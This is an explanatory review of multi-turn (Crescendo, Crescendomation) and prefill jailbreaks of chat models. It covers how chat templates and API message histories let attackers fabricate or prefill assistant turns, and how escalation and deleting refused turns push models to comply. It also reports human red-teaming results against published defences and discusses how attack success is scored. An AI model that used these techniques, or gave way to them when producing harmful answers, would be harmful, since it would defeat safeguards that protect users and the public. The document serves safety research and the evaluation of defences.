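# Multi-turn and prefill jailbreaks of chat models: attacks, automated search and defences

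## How chat models are trained to refuse and how attacks are scored

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that developers have trained to hold a conversation and to refuse requests for harmful help, such as with malware or chemical weapons. A jailbreak is an input or procedure that makes a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt noted in *Jailbroken* (2023) that jailbreaks for ChatGPT had spread on social media since its first release. Many of the early ones used a single message. Two other kinds of attack use the conversation itself. One leads the model to the forbidden answer over several exchanges, and the other supplies text in the assistant's place for the model to continue. Both depend on how chat software turns a dialogue into text and on how refusal training changes a model's output.

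### A conversation as one sequence of tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, then the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. If the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same input always gives the same answer. Chat software commonly picks tokens at random according to their probabilities instead, so the same request can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how likely the less probable tokens are to be picked.

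Chat-trained models still work by continuing a sequence of tokens, as explained in *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind the widely used Transformers software library. The chat template is the markup that turns a dialogue into a single sequence. Each message has a role: "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, or "system" for standing instructions, which usually come first. Control tokens mark where messages begin or end and which role they belong to. These markings differ between models, even between two fine-tuned from the same base model, and a model that receives the wrong ones performs far worse. After the last user message, the software normally adds the tokens that open an assistant message. Without them, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

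Only markup distinguishes what the user said from what the assistant said. The model receives its own earlier replies as text between assistant markers, in the same sequence as the rest of the conversation, so whoever assembles that sequence can insert replies the model never gave.

### What refusal training changes

Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pretraining), then fine-tune it on conversations and, in the later stages, teach it to decline harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) lists the common methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that human raters prefer, and a variant replaces the raters with an AI model. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward step. Each method produces a model that tends to recognise and decline harmful requests.

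In terms of tokens the effect is easy to state. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write the probability of the next token as

P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the request and the y's are the tokens of the answer so far. Refusal training often works by raising the probability of refusal tokens immediately after a harmful x. The model can still produce the harmful answer; the training has made that answer improbable. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, showed how much can remain. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older model from Meta, in their original wording and without any jailbreak, and drew 100 answers to each. For half of the requests, a model that they used as judge found at least one answer harmful.

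An attacker can exploit anything to the right of the bar in the formula. Multi-turn jailbreaks change x by surrounding the request with a conversation that makes the model more likely to comply. Prefill attacks change the y's to the right of the bar.

### Who writes the assistant's text

The attacks separate cleanly once one asks who wrote the words that stand between the assistant markings.

In a multi-turn jailbreak, the target model (the one under attack) writes all of the assistant's replies. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) describe the process as a loop in *SoK*, a survey of these attacks. The attacker chooses a message based on the conversation so far, the target answers, the exchange joins the history, and a judge scores the result. The loop stops when the score reaches a set threshold or the conversation reaches its turn limit. The attacker may be a person, a fixed script or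 another language model. In every case the attacker controls only the user messages, so the attack has to lead the target step by step into writing the replies that later requests build on.

An attacker can fabricate the history by writing the earlier dialogue, including the assistant's replies, rather than eliciting it from the model. The target model then produces only the last answer, in a context where it appears to have been cooperating for some time.

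In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the start of the assistant's current reply, called a prefill, and the model must continue it. The attacker fixes the first k tokens, and the model generates from token k + 1, conditioned on the request and on an opening that already agrees to it. Suppose training has raised the probability of a refusing start to 99% for some request. An attacker who only repeats the request will get a different start about once in a hundred tries. If the attacker writes the start instead, the outcome depends on the probability that the model returns to a refusal after it has apparently begun to comply. Training may have done little to raise that probability, a weakness that researchers call shallow safety alignment.

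### Chat windows, APIs and open weights

A person's access determines which of these attacks they can carry out. Someone typing into a chat window controls the user's messages and little else. Wei and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker, who cannot inspect the model's weights, change the system prompt or alter the message history. Control of the user's messages is enough for a multi-turn jailbreak. The user can also type an invented dialogue into a message, but the template will mark all of it as user text.

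An application programming interface (API), the channel through which other software calls a model, gives the caller more control. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for developers who build on Claude, describes a stateless API, meaning that each request carries the earlier turns of the conversation. The caller supplies those turns, including the assistant's. Developers have ordinary reasons to rewrite them, such as condensing a conversation that has grown too long, but an attacker can just as easily write a fabricated history into the request.

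Anthropic has recently restricted callers' ability to edit the earlier parts of a conversation. Its *Preserved thinking* describes a check on the encrypted reasoning records that its models return with their answers. If a caller sends a record back after changing the messages, tools or system prompt that preceded it, the API returns an error. The check covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on several other current models. It is meant to stop competitors from extracting the reasoning to train their own models, not to prevent jailbreaks. Callers can still send the edited conversation if they agree to have the affected records dropped.

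Prefilling through an API began as a convenience. When a program asks for an answer in JSON, a strict data format, the model may write a friendly sentence first, which breaks the program. If the answer already starts with an opening brace, the model is very unlikely to continue with anything but JSON. An earlier Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended prefilling for this purpose, for skipping preambles, and for keeping a character consistent in role play. In another of Anthropic's examples, the prefilled answer to a multiple-choice question stops just before the letter.

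Commercial support for prefilling has always been patchy. In *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) found target models that accepted prefills among the Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models of the time, but the only OpenAI model they found was the old GPT-3.5 Turbo. Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature from some of its strongest models. According to its *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, a request that ends in a partial assistant message returns an error on those models, as it already did on Fable 5, and developers should put formatting instructions in the system prompt instead.

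No provider can withdraw prefilling from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, because the attacker operates the software that builds the token sequence. In Hugging Face's library, a single option removes the tokens that would close the last message, so that the model continues it. One of the library's standard tools turns this option on automatically whenever the last message has the assistant role. If a model reasons before it answers, the caller can prefill the reasoning too. Struppek and colleagues add that a local user can turn off the input and output filters that companies rely on as a second layer of protection, which leaves only the resistance that training put into the weights.

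### Two explanations from 2023

Wei and colleagues gave the best-known general account of why refusal training fails. They tested 30 single-message jailbreak methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all long since replaced, and proposed two causes.

One way safety training fails is through competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attacker can write a request that brings these aims into conflict. In one test, researchers instructed the model to begin its answer with a harmless-looking phrase of agreement. Training rewards the model for following harmless instructions, and ordinary text that opens with such a phrase rarely continues with a refusal. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of 32 requests, drawn mostly from the developers' own safety testing. When the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting,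 the figure fell to 6%, so much of the effect came from the wording of the opening. The attack resembles prefilling, except that the model has to be induced to write the opening itself. Claude v1.3 gave no harmful answers under the same attack.

The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model has abilities it was never trained to use safely. Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, and asked for answers in Base64 too. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the requests and Claude v1.3 with 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, was safer because it mostly failed to understand the encoding. The researchers concluded that scale alone would not close the gap, since safety training would have to cover each new ability.

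The controls make both ideas plausible, though the researchers acknowledged that with closed models they could confirm them only indirectly. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses mismatched generalisation to explain why techniques that a model withstands one at a time may succeed in combination. Wei and colleagues left open the effect of several rounds of conversation.

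### Counting successes

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which it obtains a harmful answer. To compute the ASR, they need a set of requests, a judge, and a rule for counting repeated attempts.

Many studies use the same few test sets. AdvBench, from 2023, contains 520 explicitly harmful prompts, though many studies use a subset of 50 with near-duplicates removed. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 behaviours, 400 of them text-only, and includes a classifier trained to judge responses. StrongREJECT pairs 313 forbidden requests with a rubric for scoring how specific and convincing an answer is. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) introduced it in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* because existing scoring methods gave attacks much higher success ratings than human readers did.

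Early studies used word search, counting any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Most studies now use a model judge, a language model that reads the request and the answer and gives a verdict. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels, and the best matched the labels on 92.3% of 400 answers. The choice of judge can still greatly change the measured success rate. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack scored 96.0% by word search and 2.7% with a model judge.

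The counting rule deserves more attention than it usually gets, because two different quantities go by the name of ASR. One is an average over attempts: how often does a single try succeed? HarmBench works this way, with one greedily decoded answer per test case. The other counts a request as broken if at least one of K attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

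1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p at 1%, that comes to about 60% after 90 attempts, though the attack has not become any better. (An attacker who learns from each refusal does not make independent attempts, so for adaptive attacks the formula is only a guide.)

The average success rate per attempt also doesn't determine the share of requests that give way at least once over repeated attempts, because that depends on how success is spread over the requests. With 100 requests and an average of 10%, ten attempts at each will break about 65 requests if every request gives way one time in ten, but only ten if ten requests always give way and the other ninety never do. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that the two measures diverged in Llama 2. Over most sampling settings, the single-try rate stayed near 20%, while the share of requests that gave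 way at least once in 49 tries rose with the temperature. The added randomness had raised many requests from a practically zero chance of success to a small one. They object to papers that rank attacks by comparing one attack's at-least-once rate with another's single-try rate.

For a defender who faces persistent attackers, the at-least-once rate is often the relevant one, provided the number of tries is stated. In the 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues, the best single method broke 94% of the requests on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude v1.3, but for every request at least one of the 28 methods worked on each model. Struppek and colleagues report both the share of requests that any of their 23 prefill strategies broke and the share that the single best strategy broke. Even the second rate allows five tries per request. Multi-turn jailbreaks are also scored on an at-least-once basis. In the loop that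 the *SoK* survey describes, the judge scores the output after every turn and one successful output is enough, so a ten-turn conversation gives the attacker up to ten chances before any restart.

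## Crescendo: escalating a conversation step by step

Crescendo is a multi-turn jailbreak that starts with harmless questions and works towards a forbidden request in small steps. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan of Microsoft published it in April 2024 in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* and presented it at USENIX Security the following year. They assumed an attacker who can only hold an ordinary conversation with the model.

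The attacker opens with a general question on a subject close to the real goal. Later messages ask the model to expand, rework or restyle part of its last reply, and each moves the text a little closer to what the attacker wants. The paper's title, "Great, Now Write an Article About That", is a message of this kind. "That" refers to something the model has written, so the user doesn't have to name the subject. No single user message states the goal, so a filter that reads messages one at a time may find nothing to block. Companies could add the fixed text of many earlier jailbreaks to their filters once it became known. Crescendo has no fixed text to add, because each message depends on the reply before it.

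The researchers first carried out the attack by hand, on ten tasks and seven models, with at most four attempts per task. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations, though in two of these Google's output filter caught the answer and they had to confirm the success through the unfiltered API. The tasks varied widely in severity, from a drug recipe and a white nationalist manifesto to a rant full of swearing and a story in which one man cuts another with a knife. The models were 2023 and 2024 versions of GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Llama, which have all since been superseded.

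### The swear-word experiment

To find out which parts of a conversation make the model comply, the researchers took a very mild example and removed or changed one message at a time. They used Llama 2 70B because its open weights let them read its token probabilities. The goal was to get the model to write a paragraph containing a common swear word. The first message asked for a short history of English profanity, the second for a history of that one word, and the third for a paragraph "using it".

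| Messages in the conversation | Compliance with the last one |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First, second | 99.99% |
| Second, third | 17.3% |
| First, second, third | 99.9% |
| First, second, third reworded to name the word | under 1% |

The last two rows are the most informative because they share the same earlier conversation and request, and differ only in the wording of the final message. Compliance drops from near certainty to almost nothing when the user names the word instead of referring back to it. The refusal evidently depended much more on the wording of the latest message than on what the model was about to write. That would make sense if refusal training consisted mostly of requests that state their aim openly.

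Referring back was not enough on its own, however. With the first message missing, the same final request succeeded only 17.3% of the time. The researchers also fed in the model's last reply one sentence at a time and measured the probability of compliance after each addition. The probability rose as the text accumulated, except where a sentence mentioned that the word was controversial. The fourth sentence had the largest effect, but when the researchers deleted it, the probability still climbed to 100%. Deleting other influential sentences as well gave similar results, so no single sentence triggered compliance.

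These percentages are token probabilities, not counts of answers. Llama 2 usually began a refusal with "I", as in an apology, and a compliant answer with "Sure", so the researchers used the probabilities of those two opening tokens as the probabilities of failure and success. This is a reasonable shortcut for a model whose refusal training acts mainly on the start of an answer, but it can be wrong. An answer that starts with "Sure" may turn evasive or leave out the requested word, and a compliant answer may start with something else. A figure of "99.99%" therefore shows a strong preference for one opening token, but doesn't show that the model was nearly certain to comply.

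The experiment also covers just one goal and one set of wordings, so another way of naming the word might have scored well above 1%. The manual attacks show that escalation works for more serious requests, but the paper doesn't similarly break down which messages mattered in those attacks.

### The foot-in-the-door analogy

Russinovich and colleagues compare their attack to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a person who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. In the classic 1966 experiment, psychologists telephoned housewives in California with a few questions about household products. Three days later they asked to send several men to go through their cupboards for two hours. Women who had taken the first call were more than twice as likely to agree as women who heard only the large request.

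The foot-in-the-door effect is less reliable in people than its fame suggests. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, which repeated the experiment in Poland and Ukraine, notes that nobody has since found an effect as large as the original. In 2003 the tactic worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. Psychologists also dispute the cause. A common explanation is that people who have helped once come to see themselves as helpful, but Dolinski (2009) reported a serious challenge to it.

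Complying with a small request can make a language model more likely to comply with a larger one. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to insult the user. It used the requested insult 19% of the time when asked directly and 100% of the time after it had used a milder one. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested more dangerous requests on three newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Average compliance with requests for drug synthesis instructions rose from 47% to 83% when an easier request of the same kind came first.

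But the control conversations in these tests had no earlier exchange, so the small request added both a record of having agreed and a finished example of the sort of answer the user wanted. A model that continues text would tend to follow the example even if it had nothing resembling a sense of commitment. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) describes the earlier compliance in the 2026 study as scripted. If so, the models were given text in which an assistant agreed to the small request, and had not agreed to it themselves.

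Jordan's own experiments count against the idea that granting any request makes a model more compliant. Jordan asked nine recent models 60 questions that sought a negative opinion about some class of institution. When the model had first answered a harmless factual question on the same subject, compliance fell for all nine, by about 18 percentage points on average. The analogy could still hold, because a factual question is not a smaller version of a request for an opinion, and the requests were not dangerous.

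The main experiment tried the opposite tactic, door-in-the-face, in which the user asks for too much, is refused, and then asks for less. This raised compliance from 29.3% to 65.8% on Claude Opus 5 and lowered it from 24.7% to 1.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A theory of human persuasion gives no reason to expect opposite results from two models that had complied with the direct request at similar rates.

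Bullwinkel, Russinovich, Salem and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) later tested directly whether it matters that the model wrote the earlier replies itself, in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They used five successful Crescendo conversations on Llama 3 8B and on a version with extra safety training. They trained a classifier on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes for each token, to separate harmful from harmless single-turn exchanges. They then kept the final harmful answer fixed, changed what came before it, and measured how many of the answer's tokens the classifier labelled harmful.

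Far more of the answer registered as harmful when it followed a direct request than when it followed the full conversation. The share tended to fall as the researchers restored more of the earlier turns, usually most sharply when they added the first one. They also pasted the whole conversation into a single user message, which removed the markup that assigned the earlier replies to the assistant. The results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. When they hid the content of the earlier replies from the model, the harmful share rose in some conversations but barely changed in others, where the user's messages seem to have had most of the influence.

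This is hard to reconcile with commitment in the ordinary sense, since a commitment should depend on who made it. The swear-word experiment also suggests that commitment isn't the explanation, because the model had already granted two requests when it refused the one that named the word. Conditioning on context, the basic operation of any language model, accounts for both results. The evidence on authorship is limited, though, because it comes from five conversations and two versions of one small model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that their classifier may have picked up some difference between single-turn and multi-turn text other than harmfulness.

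Russinovich and Salem (2025) repeat the comparison with human psychology in *Crescendo*, a later article for the USENIX magazine, but also say more plainly that the model is "conditioned by the conversation". Psychology may still help explain why context has this effect. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models have learned from human writing the pattern of people following through on what they have begun, though nobody has yet isolated that cause. The analogy has also given attackers ideas, and *Foot-In-The-Door (2025)* describes a later multi-turn attack based explicitly on it.

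### Crescendomation

Writing a Crescendo conversation by hand takes time and some skill. A program called Crescendomation automates the work. It gives an attacker model, GPT-4 in the researchers' tests, the goal, a description of the technique and some examples of past successes. After each reply from the target, a judge estimates how far the reply fulfilled the goal. The attacker model then writes the next message using that reply, a summary of the earlier ones and the judge's estimates for each.

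Crescendomation can also back up. If a judge finds that the target has refused or that a content filter has been triggered, the program deletes the message from the target's conversation and the attacker model tries a different one. The attacker model keeps a record of the refused message, so it can avoid repeating the mistake, while the target continues from a conversation with no refusal in it. A refusal left in the conversation seems to make further refusals more likely. Jordan cites a study of multilingual attacks in which success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first reply was a refusal, although harder requests must account for some of that gap. People can also back up by hand wherever a chat service lets them edit an earlier message.

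In tests on GPT-4 that varied the number of deletions, their benefit depended on the task. The attack succeeded every time on one political misinformation task without deletions, but the extremist manifesto was difficult without them. Doubling the rounds from ten to twenty made up for only part of the loss.

GPT-4 also served as the judge, and it sometimes did not label an answer a success because the content broke safety rules, even when its output said the answer did what the attacker had asked. The researchers added a second GPT-4 judge to review the first one's reasoning and overturn such verdicts. They also checked the highest-scoring answers manually.

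### The comparison on AdvBench

Russinovich and colleagues compared Crescendomation with four other attacks on the 50-task subset of AdvBench, with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro as targets. They ran Crescendomation ten independent times on each task, with up to ten rounds per run.

Like Crescendo, two of the rival methods spread the attack over several messages. Contextual Interaction Attack writes all its preparatory questions in advance, while Chain of Attack uses a model to optimise its messages. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses an attacker model to improve a prompt over repeated attempts. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the context with invented examples of compliance.

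| Attack | GPT-4, average | GPT-4, any success | Gemini Pro, average | Gemini Pro, any success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendomation | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

The "average" columns give the share of runs that succeeded, and the "any success" columns give the share of tasks that succeeded in at least one run. Crescendomation scores highest on both measures for both models. On GPT-4, it failed in every run on only one task, which concerned suicide, and the other four attacks also failed on that task.

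The abstract gives Crescendomation's lead as 29–61% on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro. These figures are the gap in success rates divided by Crescendomation's own rate, though they could easily be mistaken for percentage points. In percentage points, the lead is 16 to 34 on GPT-4 and 40 to 59 on Gemini Pro, which is still large for a comparison of this kind.

It is less certain how much of that lead is due to the method, because the researchers did not test the attacks on equal terms. They ran Chain of Attack only once, in its default configuration, so its two figures for each model are the same. They had no code for many-shot jailbreaking and rebuilt it from the published description. They used 100 examples instead of the recommended 128 and took them from another dataset. The method's original developers might well have got better results with it.

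The scoring also favours methods that get more replies per run. One accepted reply counts as a success, so Crescendomation has up to ten chances per run in the "average" column and up to a hundred per task in the "any success" column, while many-shot jailbreaking has one per run. Crescendomation also uses feedback from the same judges that decide its final score, so it can drift towards answers that GPT-4 tends to label as successes. The manual check reduces the risk of the most serious scoring errors. Later researchers have run Crescendo on newer models under fixed budgets, which is a fairer test.

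Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the automated attack on Llama 3 8B, using the version in PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source testing toolkit, and running it 20 times on each of ten goals. The overall success rate was 64.2%, but it ranged from 23.5% to 100% depending on the goal. The automated judges' verdicts did not always match the researchers' own definition of success, and for the detailed study of activations they returned to manual attacks.

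### Beyond the benchmark

In a further test on 15 tasks and five models, escalation was sometimes unnecessary. Russinovich and colleagues list the smallest number of turns in which Crescendomation succeeded on each combination of task and model. In 13 of the 75 combinations, the first message was enough. Most of the 13 involved political or medical misinformation, on which the models of the time were weak anyway. Crescendomation needed ten turns to get a sexually explicit scene from Claude 3, and it never got either that scene or the manifesto from Llama 2. The 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 were about equally vulnerable.

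The researchers also took the questions from successful conversations with one model and sent them unchanged to GPT-4 or Gemini Pro. For most tasks, some of these reused attacks worked, even though some of the questions referred to replies the new target had never given. The reused attacks did worse than conversations written for the target, and they almost always failed on the two hardest tasks. Adapting to the replies evidently helps, but much of the effect comes from the sequence of questions itself.

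Two defences of the time, Self-Reminder and Goal Prioritization, wrap every user message in a reminder to put safety first. On GPT-4, they lowered Crescendomation's success rate on the harder tasks but made little difference to several of the easier ones. Allowing Crescendomation more rounds and more deletions partly restored its success rate. Both defences repeat a general instruction, so the model must still work out where the conversation is heading. Russinovich and colleagues suggested using Crescendomation to generate multi-turn conversations for safety training. A fixed set of test questions would work poorly for this, because each message in a real attack depends on the target's last reply. The researchers informed the affected companies three months before publication, and one company worked with them to improve its filters.

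Crescendomation averaged a 63.2% success rate against GPT-4 on 100 tasks drawn at random from HarmBench, compared with 38.9% for many-shot jailbreaking. It succeeded at least once on 91 of the tasks. The researchers then wrote the messages by hand for the remaining nine and succeeded on all of them.

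## Human testers against four published defences

By the summer of 2024, several research groups had published training methods that cut the success rates of known jailbreaks to a few per cent or zero. They measured these rates mainly with automated attacks that send the model a single message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four of these defences against experienced human attackers, who used a chat window and could send as many messages as they liked. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers. The team left Crescendo out of the comparison because its code was not yet public, so all the automated attacks they ran were single-turn.

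### The four defences

All four defences are modified versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open-weight chat model from Meta. The researchers excluded defences trained against one particular attack, and they added no input or output filters.

Representation rerouting, also called circuit breakers, changes the model's internal activations. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, who used the same defended model in their Crescendo experiments, training pushes the activations for a harmful answer towards a direction unrelated to their direction in the original model (a cosine similarity of zero), while keeping the activations for harmless text as they were. A model that starts on a harmful answer then becomes incoherent, often producing gibberish.

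Cygnet, a closed model from Gray Swan AI, uses the same idea. It also detects when harmful content has tripped the circuit breaker, and in its public chat window it then ends the conversation.

Latent adversarial training also works on activations. An adversary searches for the small change to the activations that best pushes the model towards a harmful answer, and the model learns to refuse despite it. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) combined this with two related kinds of training on Llama 3 8B. None of the six attacks they tried on the resulting model succeeded more than 6.8% of the time.

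DeRTa (Decoupled Refusal Training) teaches a model to refuse at any point in an answer. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained models on harmful answers that break off at a random point and turn into a refusal. They also trained the models to predict "sorry" as the next token at every position of a harmful answer. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, six attacks had an average success rate of 8.8% with DeRTa, compared with 70.6% with ordinary safety training.

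### Thirty minutes in a chat window

The testers attacked each defence on 240 behaviours from HarmBench, which ranged from misinformation and harassment to cybercrime and chemical weapons. They saw only the model's replies and could not edit them or prefill an answer, though they could switch between three temperature settings. Nearly all had tested at least three leading language models before release. A minority had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity at university.

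Each tester had at most 30 minutes per behaviour. If the first tester got only part of the forbidden answer, a second tried without seeing the first one's work. A human reviewer then checked any full success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a third tester tried and another reviewer checked the result. A final check by GPT-4o removed between 6% and 12% of the successes the reviewers had approved, depending on the defence.

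For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks at their default settings on the three open defences. Four needed only the model's output, while the other two also used its weights and gradients. GPT-4o screened the answers, and a person checked the ones it flagged. Human and automated attacks both counted only if a person and GPT-4o agreed that they had worked, but the human attacks had more chances to be rejected, so the scoring probably understates the testers' success a little.

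The "ensemble" row below counts a behaviour as broken if any of the six automated attacks broke it.

| Attack success rate on 240 behaviours | Representation rerouting | Latent adversarial training | DeRTa | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| Ensemble of six automated attacks | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0% (developers' own tests) |
| Best single automated attack | 5.4% | 5.8% | 35.0% | 0% (developers' own tests) |

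On the open defences, human testers beat the ensemble by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. A successful attack took them 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. Of the successful attacks, 91.62% took more than one turn.

The abstract describes success rates above 70% against defences that reported single-digit rates. This fits latent adversarial training well, but not representation rerouting, against which the human testers succeeded on about half the behaviours. It doesn't fit DeRTa either, because that defence was already weak against automated attacks. When Li and colleagues ran six of these attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model, each succeeded on between 16% and 35% of the behaviours, and together they succeeded on more than two thirds.

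Li and colleagues didn't run automated attacks on Cygnet. They took the zeros in its column from its developers' paper, which may have used a different system prompt. For the human attacks, Li and colleagues counted only the 169 behaviours that testers broke before the circuit breaker tripped. The API, unlike the chat window, let testers continue after that point, and they broke another 17.

The researchers also tested an "unlearned" version of Llama 3 8B, which they had trained to lose hazardous biosecurity knowledge. On 43 questions, the human testers' success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than the automated ensemble's. The testers, who had no technical background in biosecurity, succeeded less often here than against any of the defences tested on HarmBench, even though they had no 30-minute limit.

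### Skill, time or turns?

The human attacks, which were mostly multi-turn, did much better than the automated ones, which were all single-turn. Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the rates, because the two groups of attacks differed in much besides the number of turns. The testers were specialists who could learn how a defence behaved and change their approach, while the programs ran with standard settings. The budgets are also hard to compare, since half an hour of a person's time has no obvious equivalent in computing steps. The automated attacks had some advantages too, such as access to the weights.

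The paper describes the attacks behind the 91.62% figure as having "required" more than one turn, but testers could use as many turns as they wanted, and nobody checked whether fewer would have been enough. For future work, Li and colleagues suggest limiting human testers to a single message, which is the obvious control. They also suggest condensing multi-turn attacks into one turn, which *M2S* (2025) later did with their conversations.

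Automated attacks that adapt to feedback can do far better against representation rerouting than the 8.3% in the table. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such attack reached 100% on HarmBench against circuit breakers. On a selected set of scenarios, however, human testers collectively reached 100%, compared with 69% for an automated search.

Automated Crescendo attacks are the best evidence that the conversation matters as well as the tester's skill. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran them on the same defended model, and they succeeded in 54.2% of runs, slightly less often than on the original Llama 3 8B. In the developers' own tests of circuit breakers, single-turn attacks that the model had not seen in training succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. A program wrote the Crescendo messages, so human skill cannot explain the difference.

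PAIR helps to separate the effect of conversation from that of adaptivity, because it also learns from the target's replies but uses them to improve a single prompt. In Li and colleagues' tests, PAIR broke 5.4% of the behaviours on representation rerouting, compared with 54.2% for Crescendo in Bullwinkel and colleagues' study. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different goals, budgets and judges, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only ten goals. Still, both attacks learn from replies, so the tenfold gap is hard to explain by adaptivity alone.

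Bullwinkel and colleagues point to a plausible explanation. Circuit breakers are trained to recognise harmful activations from single exchanges, so they have little to act on once a Crescendo conversation has led the model to represent a harmful answer as mostly harmless. This explanation would apply less directly to DeRTa, which relies on detecting harm in the answer itself, and nobody in these studies tested whether it holds for that defence.

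Li and colleagues report no human success rate for the undefended Llama 3 8B, so their study cannot show how much the defences protected against human attackers. The defences also made the models less appealing to at least one tester, who wrote in an optional survey that the defended models were all too safe and that, as a user, they would look for something else.

### What a low score on single messages is worth

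The low scores from single-message attacks are poor evidence of safety whether the human testers succeeded through skill or through the extra turns, because real attackers can have both. Testers with half an hour and no access to the model's internals broke latent adversarial training on three quarters of the behaviours. A developer who saw only the ensemble result might have concluded that the defence protected nine in ten of them. A low success rate shows that the attacks tested mostly fail, and gives only a lower limit on what a determined person could do.

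Developers can still learn something from automated tests about which defence is stronger. The automated ensemble and the human testers ranked the three open defences in the same order, with representation rerouting the hardest to break and DeRTa the easiest. But the automated results were a poor guide to the size of the differences. Representation rerouting and latent adversarial training were less than two percentage points apart in the automated tests and almost 24 points apart in the human tests. The ranking also changed when Cygnet was included. It had the best automated scores, but human testers broke it more often than they broke representation rerouting. Different test conditions could explain part of that discrepancy.

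The human rates are lower limits too. Li and colleagues note that a malicious user usually wants answers to a few questions and can spend far longer than 30 minutes on each, or bring in more people. Developers can't easily run such tests for every new defence, because human testing costs orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks.

### The conversations as a test set

Li and colleagues notified the defences' developers, then released successful attacks from the study as a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ). It contains 537 conversations with 2,912 prompts, or between five and six per conversation on average. Researchers must apply for access, and the licence prohibits commercial use.

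The public version leaves out all of the models' replies. It also leaves out sensitive and export-controlled material, including many of the requests about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical weapons. The success rates in the table imply about 685 successful HarmBench attacks, so more than a fifth of them must be missing from the dataset. It therefore underrepresents some of the most dangerous requests. It also includes only successful attacks, so researchers cannot use it to learn how they differ from failed ones.

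Later researchers have used MHJ mostly to test systems that try to detect attacks in progress. *Defensive M2S* (2026) used a subset of 195 samples, 102 of them attacks, for preliminary checks on a model trained to flag unsafe conversations. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) combined the attacks with ordinary conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs, to test a guard that updates its score after every turn. They had to simulate the model replies missing from MHJ, and these may differ from the replies the human testers were answering, in which case the testers' next messages don't quite fit the conversation.

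The messages in MHJ are fixed and cannot adapt to a new defence, so replaying them also shares a weakness with the tests that the study criticised. Nasr and colleagues argue that success against fixed collections of old attacks gives a false sense of security, and that new attacks often break most easily the very defences that had stopped almost everything in standard public tests.

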